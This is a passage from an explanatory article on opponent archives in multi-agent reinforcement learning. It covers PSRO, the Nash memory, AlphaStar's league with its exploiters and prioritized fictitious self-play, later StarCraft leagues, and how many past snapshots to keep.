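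|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.4, 20.0 | 34.2% | 28.2, 26.6 | 5.5% |
| Medium | 23.1, 9.1 | 62.5% | 27.0, 23.5 | 8.2% |
| Large | 20.2, 5.7 | 71.7% | 18.7, 15.9 | 15.0% |

The PSRO variant in the table, *deep cognitive hierarchies*, trains a fixed number of levels, here ten, at the same time. Each policy trains against a mixture of policies from its own level and those below. These opponents are saved copies that the system replaces periodically as the originals improve, so they are less fixed than in ordinary PSRO.

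Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the large map, three levels reduced the loss to 24.6 per cent, five to 15.6 per cent and ten to 15.0 per cent. The top policy alone had a higher loss than the mixture on the small and medium maps, at 14.7 and 27 per cent, but a lower loss on the large map, at 11.8 per cent. Training against a varied set of opponents therefore seems to have helped even when the final agent was a single policy.

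The results don't show how much of the improvement came from the archive. The ten-level system trained 20 policies, while independent learning trained two, so it probably used far more computation. The scores also combine both players' points, so they don't show how hard either player was to beat. In two other games, about collecting apples and reaching destinations, independent learners scored almost as well with new partners as with the partners they had trained with. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that those games didn't require the players to coordinate.

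Their poker experiments test exploitability more directly. In Leduc hold'em, PSRO and its parallel variant improved faster at first than neural fictitious self-play, which uses one network for best responses and another for the average policy. But their progress levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play eventually became less exploitable, despite PSRO's better weighting of its archive. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because PSRO chooses a whole policy at the start of each game, while the averaging network can learn a precise mixture for each decision. PSRO did better against a set of fixed poker programs, possibly because it had trained to exploit particular opponents.

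### The Nash memory

Researchers in evolutionary computation, who bred populations of competing strategies, also had trouble with cycling and forgetting, and they separately developed a similar method. In 2003, the year McMahan and colleagues published double oracle, Ficici and Pollack introduced the *Nash memory*, an archive with two parts. One part holds the strategies that have weight in the current Nash mixture. The other has limited space and holds strategies with zero weight that may become useful again.

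When the evolutionary search finds a strategy that beats the mixture, the algorithm solves the game among the new strategy and all the strategies in both parts. An old strategy can then return to the mixture, as rock does in the third round of the example. If the second part is full, the algorithm has to discard a strategy.

Ficici and Pollack compared this memory with the *hall of fame*, an older archive of the best individuals from past generations, on the intransitive numbers game. In the version that Wang's 2017 thesis describes, each strategy is a list of whole numbers. When two strategies are compared, the winner is the one with the higher number at the position where their numbers are closest without being equal.

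For example, (4, 2) beats (2, 6) because the numbers are closest in the first position and 4 is higher than 2. (2, 6) beats (7, 3), and (7, 3) beats (4, 2), both in the second position. These three strategies form a cycle, but the game also allows real progress, because the list with the highest allowed number in every position beats all others. The game can therefore show whether an archive helps a population improve overall or leaves it going round a cycle.

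The original Nash memory worked only for symmetric games, where both players have the same options. Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis (2006), in *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games*, extended it to games where the players' options differ. They describe the original as guaranteeing steady progress towards a Nash equilibrium. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the mixture at least breaks even against everything in the archive, so if the algorithm discards nothing, the set of opponents the mixture can match keeps growing.

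Exploitability can still rise, because the most damaging opponent may not be in the archive yet. Suppose scissors wins 5 points against paper, while the other two wins earn 1. An archive of rock alone has an exploitability of 1. Adding paper moves all the Nash weight to paper, and exploitability rises to 5.

### The cost of the weights

Unlike fictitious play, PSRO needs a payoff table, with enough games played for each pairing to estimate its average score. In a symmetric two-player game, an archive of 100 policies has 4,950 different pairings, so at 1,000 games each, the table would take almost five million games. For n players with K policies each, the table has Kⁿ entries, which is a million for three players with 100 policies each.

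Every round also requires new training runs. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) ran PSRO for 100 rounds on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards. Each round used 10,000 training games per player, for a total of two million, not counting any games played for the payoff table.

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, also proved that double oracle can need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the size of the game's description. For games written out as a tree of moves, their proof assumes the algorithm breaks ties between equilibria or best responses in the least helpful way. For games that move between partly hidden states, which can have much shorter descriptions, the result holds however the algorithm breaks ties.

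Suppose two players each choose a whole number up to some limit, and the bigger number wins. If the archive starts with 0 and all wins score the same, every bigger number is an equally good response. With luck, the first response added could be the highest number, but unlucky choices would add 1, then 2, then 3. If narrower wins score slightly more, the best response is always one higher than the current number, so the archive has to grow one number at a time. When the numbers have 20 binary digits, double oracle needs about a million rounds to reach the top, and each extra digit doubles the number of rounds. This game has no cycles, and the Nash mixture always puts all its weight on the newest snapshot, so the older ones don't help.

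These are worst cases, and the robot planner never needed more than 47 rounds in its reported tests. But they show that a short archive is not guaranteed to be enough.

### What newer versions save

Deep cognitive hierarchies and the later Pipeline PSRO train several policies in parallel, which shortens the wait but requires more computers and doesn't reduce the total amount of training. Other methods reuse what earlier policies learned. NeuPL, for example, represents many strategies with a single network, so a new strategy can start with skills already learned for the others.

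*Online Double Oracle* (2022) combines double oracle with a learning rule that keeps adjusting to the opponent's play. After T rounds, its average shortfall compared with the best fixed strategy is at most a constant times √(k log k / T), where k is the number of strategies the algorithm effectively uses. This can be much smaller than the number in the full game. For a given k, halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

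*Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to play archived policies against each other. Its method adjusts the archive's weights during training to make the learner's score as low as possible, so the games that train the new policy also determine the weights. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, the paper reports 50 times faster training and 10 times better use of data than existing PSRO methods, with similar exploitability.

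This change also prevents the rise in exploitability in the five-point scissors example, at least when training finds exact solutions. With only rock and paper in the archive, the method would give rock a weight of 5/7 and paper 2/7. Paper and scissors would each earn 5/7 of a point against this mixture, and rock would lose. Exploitability would fall from 1 to 5/7 instead of rising to 5. Adding another snapshot could never raise the lowest exploitability that a mixture can reach, because the old mixture would still be available.

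Ordinary PSRO runs separate games to train each player's new policy. *Joint experience best response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) instead records one set of games between the current meta-strategies and uses it to train every player's new policy. In a two-player game, this halves the number of training games.

The simplest version worked in Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, but stalled in Leduc hold'em because the recorded games contain only what the archived agents already do. If the archive consists of rock and paper, scissors never appears in the recordings, so a new agent can't learn from them that scissors beats paper. The most successful remedy was for each player to follow its unfinished new policy half of the time while recording. This came close to ordinary PSRO's accuracy in Leduc hold'em with half as many training games. Making every tenth round an ordinary PSRO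 round closed the remaining gap, with about 55 per cent as many training games as ordinary PSRO.

The evidence for this remedy is experimental. The paper proves that the final mixtures are within ε + 2Rδ of equilibrium, where ε is the error in the best responses, δ is the share of exploratory play and R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. The method worked best when δ was one half, which makes the bound at least R. No player can gain more than R by changing strategy, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that setting. The poker tests also averaged only three runs and calculated best responses without deep networks. In tests that did use deep networks, on three simulated movement games, the method performed about as well as PSRO, though the researchers could only estimate exploitability.

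The saving also depends on players needing separate training runs. In a symmetric game where both players share an archive, ordinary PSRO can already train one new policy for both.

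## How did the AlphaStar league use its frozen players, and how much did they help?

In 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II, above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. It trained in a *league*, a population of agents that built up an archive of almost 900 snapshots. The archive grew while the agents were still learning, whereas PSRO trains each new policy against a fixed archive. The league used a simple formula based on win rates to choose each agent's opponents. Many of the agents were *exploiters*, which train to find weaknesses in other agents and don't have to be strong against everyone.

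In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Each plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different buildings and units. DeepMind's October 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* compares three Protoss units to rock, paper and scissors. DeepMind had found that fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong agents in the game. The post likens exploiters to friends who help a player practise, since a friend with one awkward strategy can expose the player's flaws without being able to beat everyone else.

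### Three kinds of agent

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league of 12 agents that trained for 44 days. Each of the game's three races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All 12 started as copies of networks trained to imitate human players, and each played about 16,000 games at once.

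| Agent | Opponents | When the league saves a snapshot | When the agent resets to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents and all snapshots | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their older snapshots if it is losing badly | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every snapshot |
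| League exploiter | All snapshots | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a snapshot, with 25% probability |

An agent learned from about 50,000 steps a second, so 2 billion steps took around 11 hours. A main exploiter therefore had less than a day to progress from imitating human play to beating a main agent before it was reset. Resetting gave it a chance to find a different specialist strategy, whereas it might gradually have become another all-round player if it had kept training.

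The main agents learned only from games against one another and against snapshots. When an exploiter found a weakness, the main agent could learn to fix it only after the league had frozen a copy of the exploiter. That snapshot also preserved the winning strategy after the exploiter had reset and lost it. The archive therefore served to expose the main agents to the exploiters' strategies as well as to their own past ones.

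Each main agent divided its training games as follows:

- 35 per cent were self-play against the current main agents.
- 50 per cent were against the whole archive, with opponents chosen by *prioritized fictitious self-play* (PFSP).
- 15 per cent were against past main exploiters and "forgotten" main-agent snapshots that the agent could no longer beat. If there were none, these games became self-play.

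### Choosing opponents by win rate

Fictitious self-play draws all past agents equally often. Vinyals and colleagues argue that this wastes many games on opponents that the learner beats almost every time. PFSP draws snapshot B with probability

f(win rate against B) / sum of f(win rate against C) over all candidates C

where f is one of two functions of the learner's win rate x. The usual choice is (1 − x)^p, which favours the opponents that beat the learner most. A larger p concentrates the games more heavily on them. The alternative is x(1 − x), which favours opponents close to the learner's own level.

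The table shows both functions for an archive of four snapshots, with p = 2.

| Learner's win rate | (1 − x)² | Share of games | x(1 − x) | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The alternative suits a struggling agent, because such an agent can learn little from an opponent that always wins. The league used this alternative for main exploiters and for struggling main agents.

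The usual function makes the biggest difference when a dangerous opponent is rare. Suppose an archive has 100 snapshots, and the learner wins 90 per cent of its games against 99 of them but only 10 per cent against the last, an exploiter. Fictitious self-play gives the exploiter 1 per cent of the games. The learner still wins 89 per cent overall, so training puts little pressure on it to change. PFSP with p = 2 gives the exploiter 45 per cent of the games, and this share falls to 20 per cent once the learner wins half its games against it. Vinyals and colleagues describe this weighting as a rough way of improving the learner's worst result instead of its average result.

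In rock-paper-scissors, this weighting can also stop an agent from cycling through strategies. Suppose the archive has one snapshot for each move, and the learner plays rock 40 per cent of the time and the other moves 30 per cent each. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rates against rock, paper and scissors are 50, 45 and 55 per cent. PFSP with p = 2 then draws the three snapshots 33, 40 and 27 per cent of the time. Against this mixture, rock loses about 0.13 points per game, while paper and scissors gain about 0.06 and 0.07, so the learner starts to play rock less often. Equal weights would give it no reason to do so. The correction depends on the learner changing its strategy in small steps, because a learner that jumped to the best response each time would keep switching from one pure move to another.

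PFSP needs only the learner's win rates, so it is simpler than solving the whole payoff table for a Nash equilibrium. But unlike Nash weighting, it gives a strategy more games when the archive holds more copies of it. If ten of the 100 snapshots were copies of one exploiter, they would together get 90 per cent of the games.

PFSP is still in use. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) uses it to choose among snapshots saved every 200 training updates, along with a frozen copy of an existing strong agent.

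### How a beaten ancestor comes back

A snapshot that the learner always beats has a weight of zero under both functions, so PFSP stops choosing it. This saves games, but the learner also loses the practice that maintained its skill against that snapshot. If the league never updated the win rate, the learner could forget how to beat the snapshot and never face it again.

The league therefore kept re-estimating the win rates, partly by running extra evaluation games on separate computers. If the learner's estimated win rate against the last snapshot in the table drops from 1.0 to 0.6, that snapshot's weight rises from 0 to 0.16, which gives it about 15 per cent of the PFSP games.

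In a large archive, an ancestor that the main agent has forgotten how to beat may get few ordinary PFSP games, because many other snapshots are also hard to beat. The reserved 15 per cent of the main agent's training can add more practice against that ancestor, because those games draw opponents from a much smaller group.

DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source version of the league, shows one way to choose the opponent in these games. The learner plays a past main exploiter that it beats less than 30 per cent of the time, if there is one. Otherwise, it plays a main-agent snapshot that it beats less than 70 per cent of the time, or a current main agent if there is no such snapshot.

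The 70 per cent test can wrongly flag a recent snapshot as forgotten. A snapshot from an hour ago is almost as strong as the learner, so the learner may win only about half the games against it without having forgotten anything. DI-engine's code includes a stricter test, but its programmers have disabled it. Older snapshots are normally easier to beat, so this test works back from the newest until it finds one that is harder to beat than the snapshot saved just after it.

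### Remembering and improving

To find out what the archive contributed, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments with one map, one match-up (Protoss against Protoss) and no exploiters. Training stopped after 10 billion steps, which would take just over two days at the full league's speed.

The AlphaStar team measured strength by Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents. They measured forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over the training run.

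| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current agent only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Archive, equal weights (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Archive, PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

With self-play alone, the agent usually had at least one ancestor that it beat less than half the time. All three methods with an archive reduced this forgetting by about the same amount. Their results of 69, 70 and 71 per cent are too close to show that one way of choosing snapshots reduced forgetting more than another.

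The agents that played only snapshots improved much more slowly. A current copy is always near the learner's level and has the newest strategies, while even the latest snapshot may be hours old. PFSP closed about a third of the Elo gap between fictitious self-play and ordinary self-play, presumably by wasting fewer games on weak opponents. An agent that divided its games equally between self-play and PFSP could still beat its ancestors and was no weaker than one trained by self-play alone.

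That agent's Elo was only 21 points higher than with self-play alone, which means one to three extra wins per hundred games. So the archive mostly improved the agent's worst match-ups and hardly changed its average strength. A researcher who looked only at Elo might have concluded that the archive was unnecessary.

The forgetting test favours archive methods, because it measures performance against the same kind of ancestors that agents trained with an archive have already played. The test was also fairly short, and if the league saved snapshots every 2 billion steps, as in the full run, an agent would have had only about five ancestors by the end. All four agents also seem to have had AlphaStar's penalty for moving away from the human-imitating policy, so this penalty alone didn't prevent forgetting.

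PFSP beat fictitious self-play on Elo and, according to Vinyals and colleagues, also produced a stronger population and a less exploitable solution.

*FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) tested PFSP without exploiters in a simple fighting game where no attack is best against every defence. The researchers trained five agents with each of four methods, then trained new opponents specifically to beat the finished agents. In direct matches, the PFSP agents had a positive average score against those from each of the other methods. But they were not significantly harder for the new opponents to exploit than agents trained with the standard learning algorithm PPO and no archive. The researchers tuned all the methods only lightly, and the new opponents may have missed some weaknesses.

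### What the exploiters added

In the same small StarCraft setting, Vinyals and colleagues added exploiters to a league that already used self-play and PFSP.

| League | Main agent's Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

*Relative population performance* compares whole leagues instead of single agents. It is the average result when two leagues play each other, each using the mixture of its members that does best against the other league.

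Suppose the opposing league has a rock player and a paper player. A league with only a rock player scores 0 per cent, because the other side can always choose paper. Adding a scissors player lets it score 33 per cent by choosing rock two thirds of the time and scissors otherwise. Adding a paper player as well raises the score to 67 per cent. A league can therefore improve by gaining a missing strategy, even if none of its existing members gets stronger. However, the measure can't detect a weakness that no player in either league can exploit.

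Adding exploiters raised the main agent's Elo by 284 points, while mixing prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) into self-play raised it by 21. So the archive helped much more when it included opponents trained to find the agent's weaknesses than when it held only the agent's own past versions.

Some of the gain may come from extra computation. The full league had three exploiters for every main agent, so if the small experiment kept that ratio, its complete version trained four agents instead of one. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), who studied a smaller StarCraft league in *TStarBot-X*, suspect that the same amount of data from the main agent's own fictitious self-play might work about as well as league exploiters, but they didn't test this.

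A similar problem affects a comparison in *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models*, a 2026 thesis. League training reached the highest Elo of five methods in a match between two copies of the same Street Fighter character, but it used around 700 million training steps, while PSRO used around 250 million. The thesis does show that exploiters can work outside StarCraft, since one main exploiter beat every earlier snapshot of the opposing main agent with high probability.

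Some researchers add unfamiliar opponents without training exploiters. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents draw 75 per cent of their opponents from their own past and the rest from a fixed set of 20 other policies. Four of these had learned only to drive fast laps alone, and the other 16 were snapshots from a separate training run. The paper explains that an agent's own snapshots tend to have similar habits, so they don't prepare it for other driving styles. Using a fixed set takes less compute than training exploiters, but the set can't adapt when the agent develops a new weakness.

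### Signs of drift in the full league

Vinyals and colleagues looked for cycling and forgetting in the 44-day league by calculating the Nash weights of its snapshots at different times. They used these weights only for analysis, not to choose opponents. Most of the weight was always on recent agents. For example, main-agent snapshot 40 entered the Nash mixture when it was saved on day 20, and newer agents had completely replaced it by day 25.

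This is good evidence against large-scale cycling. If the newest agents had lost the ability to beat an old strategy, the snapshots that used it should have regained weight, as rock does in the double oracle example. The Nash mixture is safe against every snapshot in the archive, but a single agent in the mixture might still lose to an old opponent. The weights also give no information about strategies that no agent in the league found.

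An earlier league, which trained for 14 days, showed the same pattern. DeepMind's January 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* reports that the Nash weights in that league favoured the newest agents. The final player in that version was a set of agents drawn from the Nash mixture. The later version used a single main agent for each race, so that agent's network had to hold all the necessary strategies.

Vinyals and colleagues used the full league's payoff table to count cycles, meaning trios of players in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in at least 70 per cent of games. About 3,000,000 of these cycles included an exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents.

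The league had more exploiters than main agents, but this only partly explains why most cycles included an exploiter. Han and colleagues estimate that each main agent left 86 snapshots. If so, about one in 40 of the possible trios with an exploiter formed a cycle, compared with about one in 14,000 of those without. The exploiters kept producing strategies that countered one another, while the main agents mostly improved steadily.

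Training against the archive may partly explain why the main agents cycled little. They may also have cycled little without it, since they started from human strategies and were penalized for moving away from them. Nobody ran the full league for 44 days without an archive, so the evidence doesn't separate these explanations.

The researchers also tested the main agents against 17 strategies from outside the league, including early flying units and a cannon rush, in which a player builds defensive cannons next to the enemy base. They chose the strategies by hand and trained an agent to follow each one. The main agents beat more of these strategies as training continued. The graph's caption has this trend reversed, but its axis and the paper's text support this reading. The result suggests that the main agents learned skills in the league that worked beyond the archive, although winning 81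 of 160 games was enough for a strategy to count as beaten.

The main exploiters' performance fell over the 44 days, which Vinyals and colleagues interpret as a sign that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. But the exploiters might also have become worse at finding weaknesses, since each restarted from an imitation of human play while the main agents kept improving. Later work with smaller leagues gives some support to the second explanation.

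### When the exploiters can't keep up

Han and colleagues at Tencent tried to reproduce the league with about a fiftieth of AlphaStar's training speed. They used only the Zerg race and trained one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. PFSP still achieved its basic purpose, as the main agent kept surpassing its past versions. But within five days, agents throughout the league were making mostly the same five kinds of unit, and the others had gradually disappeared. An earlier 20-day run with a different network had much the same result.

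Training an exploiter for as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days between resets. The researchers shortened this period, but that left the exploiters too little time. They could hardly catch up with the main agent, and catching up became harder as the main agent improved. Snapshots of weak exploiters add little to an archive, because PFSP rarely chooses opponents that the learner can easily beat.

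Lack of computation may not be the only reason for the narrow range of units. Han and colleagues point out that AlphaStar's Zerg agent used only four kinds of unit in its published games against human Zerg players. Zerg-versus-Zerg matches may reward fewer strategies. AlphaStar's league also trained all three races together, which probably made the league more diverse.

To restore variety, Han and colleagues replaced the league exploiters with three new types:

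- *Specific exploiters* start from one of six networks that imitate human games with a particular unit or strategy.
- *Evolutionary exploiters* restart from whichever past evolutionary exploiter does best against the main agent.
- *Adaptive evolutionary exploiters* restart from a past exploiter that wins between 20 and 50 per cent of its games against the main agent, preferably close to half. If there is none, they go back to the imitation network.

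The last two types use snapshots as both starting points and opponents, so an exploiter can build on earlier discoveries. The new league produced a much wider range of units and saved 117 agents in 33 days. By the end, its main agent beat almost all of the saved agents more than half the time. It also won four out of five games against a human player ranked at Master level, the tier below Grandmaster. Part of the added variety came directly from the six human strategies, so that part doesn't show that the league had become better at inventing new ones.

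Stronger exploiters caused a different problem. For a while, one of them blocked the entrance to its base with buildings and then attacked with flying units called Mutalisks. The main agent learned to build anti-air defences whenever an opponent blocked its own entrance, even if the main agent had seen no sign of flying units. PFSP makes this kind of mistake more likely, because one strong exploiter can take up a large share of the training games. Han and colleagues also found that evolutionary exploiters needed long training periods. Otherwise, the league filled with strong exploiters that used similar strategies, and the main agent's estimates of its chances of winning changed sharply.

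In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) built their own version of AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually stopped being able to beat the main agent. They suspected this happened because an exploiter with no guidance has too many possible strategies to search. Their system, ROA-Star, keeps some unguided exploiters but gives others a build order, which is the sequence of buildings and units at the start of a game. Each guided exploiter keeps the same build order until it resets.

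Some guided exploiters get build orders that already work well for the main agent. These exploiters start as copies of the latest main agent and focus on controlling their units better. Others get build orders that the main agent struggles to carry out. They start from the imitation network and earn a reward for each correct step until their first mistake, so they can't skip the difficult parts.

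ROA-Star also trains its agents to work out the opponent's strategy and rewards them for scouting. Huang and colleagues tested these changes separately by training each version for five days and finding its main agent's lowest win rate against the main agents from the other versions:

| Version | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar's method | 6% |
| With random build orders for exploiters | 12% |
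| With opponent prediction and scouting | 19% |
| With ROA-Star's exploiters | 21% |
| With both (ROA-Star) | 50% |

The new exploiters helped more than random build orders, but they account for only part of ROA-Star's improvement. An agent needs opponents that expose its weaknesses, but it must also recognise what an opponent is doing early enough to respond.

After ten days of training with the same computing resources, the copied AlphaStar agent won an average of 70 per cent of its games against all the agents from both leagues, and ROA-Star won 84 per cent. In their worst match-ups, the AlphaStar copy won 1 per cent and ROA-Star won 44 per cent, so the copy had at least one severe weakness that its own league had not fixed. The original AlphaStar trained for 44 days with much more computation, so it may have been less vulnerable. But Huang and colleagues note that it also lost easily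 to cannon rushes in some of its published games, even though its developers had included a cannon rush among their 17 test strategies.

The full ROA-Star run lasted 50 days and produced 768 agents. Huang and colleagues then invited three professional players to play 20 games each against the final main agent and encouraged them to look for weaknesses. The agent won 10 games against each of two players and 12 against the third. It was ahead of all three early on, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played and tried new strategies.

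## How many past agents must be kept, and which?

AlphaStar's league saved almost 900 snapshots, while an archive for rock-paper-scissors needs only three. Anyone who builds an archive has to decide how often to save a snapshot, which snapshots to discard, how to draw opponents from the rest, and how many games the agent should play against its current self. Most projects have made these choices by rule of thumb, and only a few have compared the options.

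### The hall of fame

The best-known early design is the *hall of fame*, which Rosin and Belew (1997) developed for populations of game-playing programs that evolve against each other. After each generation, the algorithm copies the program with the most wins into the archive. Later programs play a sample of these past champions as well as opponents from their own generation.

Rosin and Belew used two test games, three-dimensional tic-tac-toe and a four-pile version of Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from piles. According to *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm*, they found Nim hard to learn through competition, even though its strategies are simple to encode.

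*Shared sampling* is a method for picking varied opponents. It takes the program that won most often in the last generation, then the one that did best against the opponents the first had trouble with, and so on. Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, report that Rosin also tried shared sampling on the hall of fame and found that a random sample worked just as well.

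Lubberts and Miikkulainen evolved networks to play Go on small boards, then switched off one technique at a time. The full system took an average of 7 generations to beat the program GNU Go. The average rose to 12 without the hall of fame, 20 without shared sampling and 29 without *fitness sharing*, which gives extra credit for beating an opponent that few others can beat. The hall of fame therefore helped less than the two techniques that encourage variety. But GNU Go plays badly on such small boards, and the time to beat it doesn't measure forgetting, which the hall of fame was meant to prevent.

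A hall of fame can also limit a population's progress. If a learner draws opponents from the archive with equal probability, the newest champion's share of the games shrinks as the archive grows, as in fictitious play. Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, call this ossification, because a growing part of the selection pressure never changes. They cite experiments by Nolfi and Floreano in which individuals evolved with a hall of fame were better at beating their own ancestors but, in the more complex settings, did worse against individuals evolved without one.

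### Five recipes

Later projects have mostly dealt with this by reserving a fixed share of games for the newest agent. The table compares five recipes:

- DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used an opponent pool in 2016, which Qin, Pang and Yu (2019) describe in *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models*.
- Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies to wrestle, race and take penalty kicks.
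- OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019. OpenAI describes its training in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).
- Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, trained simulated robots in sumo, fencing, air hockey and boxing.
- Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated drones to catch another drone.

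| Recipe | When it saves a snapshot | Games reserved for the newest agent | How it draws the other opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Every 500 iterations | None | One from the pool for each batch of games |
| Bansal and colleagues | Every iteration | None | Evenly from a window of recent history |
| OpenAI Five | Every 10 iterations | 80% | By a quality score |
| Rho and colleagues | Every 2,000 updates | 60–80% | Evenly from all older snapshots |
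| Gavin and Bronz | When the learner does well enough against the whole opposing pool | 50% | By PFSP, favouring hard opponents |

The saving intervals aren't directly comparable, because an iteration means a different amount of training in each project. The reserved shares are easier to compare. The best evidence for them comes from AlphaStar's small experiment, in which agents that played only against snapshots forgot little but improved slowly. It included an even split but not 80 per cent, so it doesn't show which share is best.

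OpenAI Five's quality score is an alternative to keeping a table of win rates. The system draws snapshot i with a probability pᵢ proportional to e raised to the power of its score. A new snapshot starts with the highest score in the pool. Whenever the learner beats snapshot i, the score falls by

0.01 / (N × pᵢ)

where N is the number of snapshots. When the learner loses, the score stays the same. Dividing by pᵢ makes up for how seldom the learner meets some snapshots, so the average rate at which a score falls depends only on the learner's win rate. A snapshot that the learner hasn't played for a while keeps its score while the others fall. Its share of the games therefore creeps up until the learner plays it again, which gives the system a chance to notice forgetting.

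### How far back to look

Bansal and colleagues compared four windows in a sumo game, where each agent tries to knock its opponent over or push it out of the ring. They trained one agent with each window and then played the four against one another. They did this with two simulated bodies, a two-legged humanoid and a four-legged "ant". Some games were draws, so the win and loss rates don't add up to 100 per cent.

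| Training opponents | Humanoid: wins, losses | Ant: wins, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25%, 53% | 34%, 41% |
| Newest fifth of history | 40%, 40% | 36%, 42% |
| Newest half of history | 63%, 17% | 36%, 41% |
| Full history | 35%, 54% | 50%, 32% |

Training against only the latest version gave the fewest wins for both bodies, but the best window differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid can't stand up and loses within a few steps. If so, the learner would gain almost nothing from playing very early humanoids. Some of the differences could also be luck, since different random seeds often led to different behaviour in these games.

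A window that covers the newest half of the training history grows as training continues. A snapshot from iteration 1,000 stays in it until iteration 2,000. A window of the last K snapshots is simpler, but it always covers the same amount of training. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that best-responds to its last two snapshots plays rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, rock, rock and so on. It still cycles, at half the speed of a learner that responds only to its latest snapshot.

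In *Colosseum RL*, Shmakov, Lanier and colleagues (2019) tried windows of 4 and 16 snapshots in a four-player version of Tron, a game in which players try to make their opponents crash. In one ranking of 12 players, the agents with 4 snapshots came third and ninth, and those with 16 came fifth and seventh. The top two had trained only against a simple hand-written program. This is weak evidence against archives, because the training was short and three of the 12 players were versions of that program. But the ranking shows no benefit from the longer window.

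### The arithmetic of a thousand snapshots

An archive of 1,000 snapshots contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairings. At 1,000 games per pairing, a full payoff table would take almost 500 million games, and adding one more snapshot would take another million.

If the learner doesn't need a payoff table, a large archive requires little more than storage. But suppose only one of the 1,000 snapshots uses a strategy that the learner has forgotten how to beat. With even sampling, the learner's chance of meeting that snapshot at least once in n games against the archive is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 per cent after 1,000 games and 99 per cent after about 4,600. If the learner plays 80 per cent of its games against its current self, it needs about 23,000 games in total to reach 99 per cent.

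Deep reinforcement learning usually involves far more games than that, so the learner will almost certainly play against the ancestor. The harder problem, which PFSP addresses, is that completely relearning the lost skill would raise the learner's overall win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so training puts little pressure on it to do so.

Some training systems can also use only a few opponents at a time. Rho and colleagues had enough memory for ten frozen opponents, which they redrew every 200 updates from a pool that held about 35 snapshots by the end of training. With a pool that size, if the newest snapshot gets 70 per cent of the draws, any particular older one has a 41 per cent chance of not being drawn in the 2,000 updates between saves. The final agents still won or drew more than half of their games against every saved snapshot, so the gaps don't seem to have done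 serious harm.

### Which snapshots to discard

Suppose the archive has room for only 100 of the 1,000 snapshots. Keeping the last 100 loses the vital ancestor if it is older than that. A *uniform reservoir*, like the one neural fictitious self-play uses for its records, has a 10 per cent chance of holding the ancestor. If it does, the learner plays the ancestor in one game in a hundred. The average exposure is the same as with the full archive, but in any one run the learner gets either ten times as much practice against the ancestor or none.

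A reservoir is much less likely to lose a strategy that lasted for a while. If 50 snapshots used it, the chance of losing all of them is about 0.5 per cent. Saving more often doesn't help if opponents are drawn evenly from the snapshots, because each period of training still gets the same share of games. With a window of the last K snapshots, saving ten times as often is harmful, because the window then covers a tenth as much history. Miconi and Channon also point out that champions from neighbouring generations tend to be alike once evolution settles down, so a short window may contain little variety.

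The third option is to keep a snapshot only if its results in the payoff table differ from those of every snapshot already there. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 snapshots play one strategy, 99 play another and the vital ancestor plays a third. Removing the duplicates leaves three snapshots, and sampling them equally gives the ancestor a third of the archive games instead of a thousandth. The drawback is that testing each candidate against the archive takes computation. Two snapshots can also have identical results against every archived opponent and still differ against a strategy no agent has found yet.

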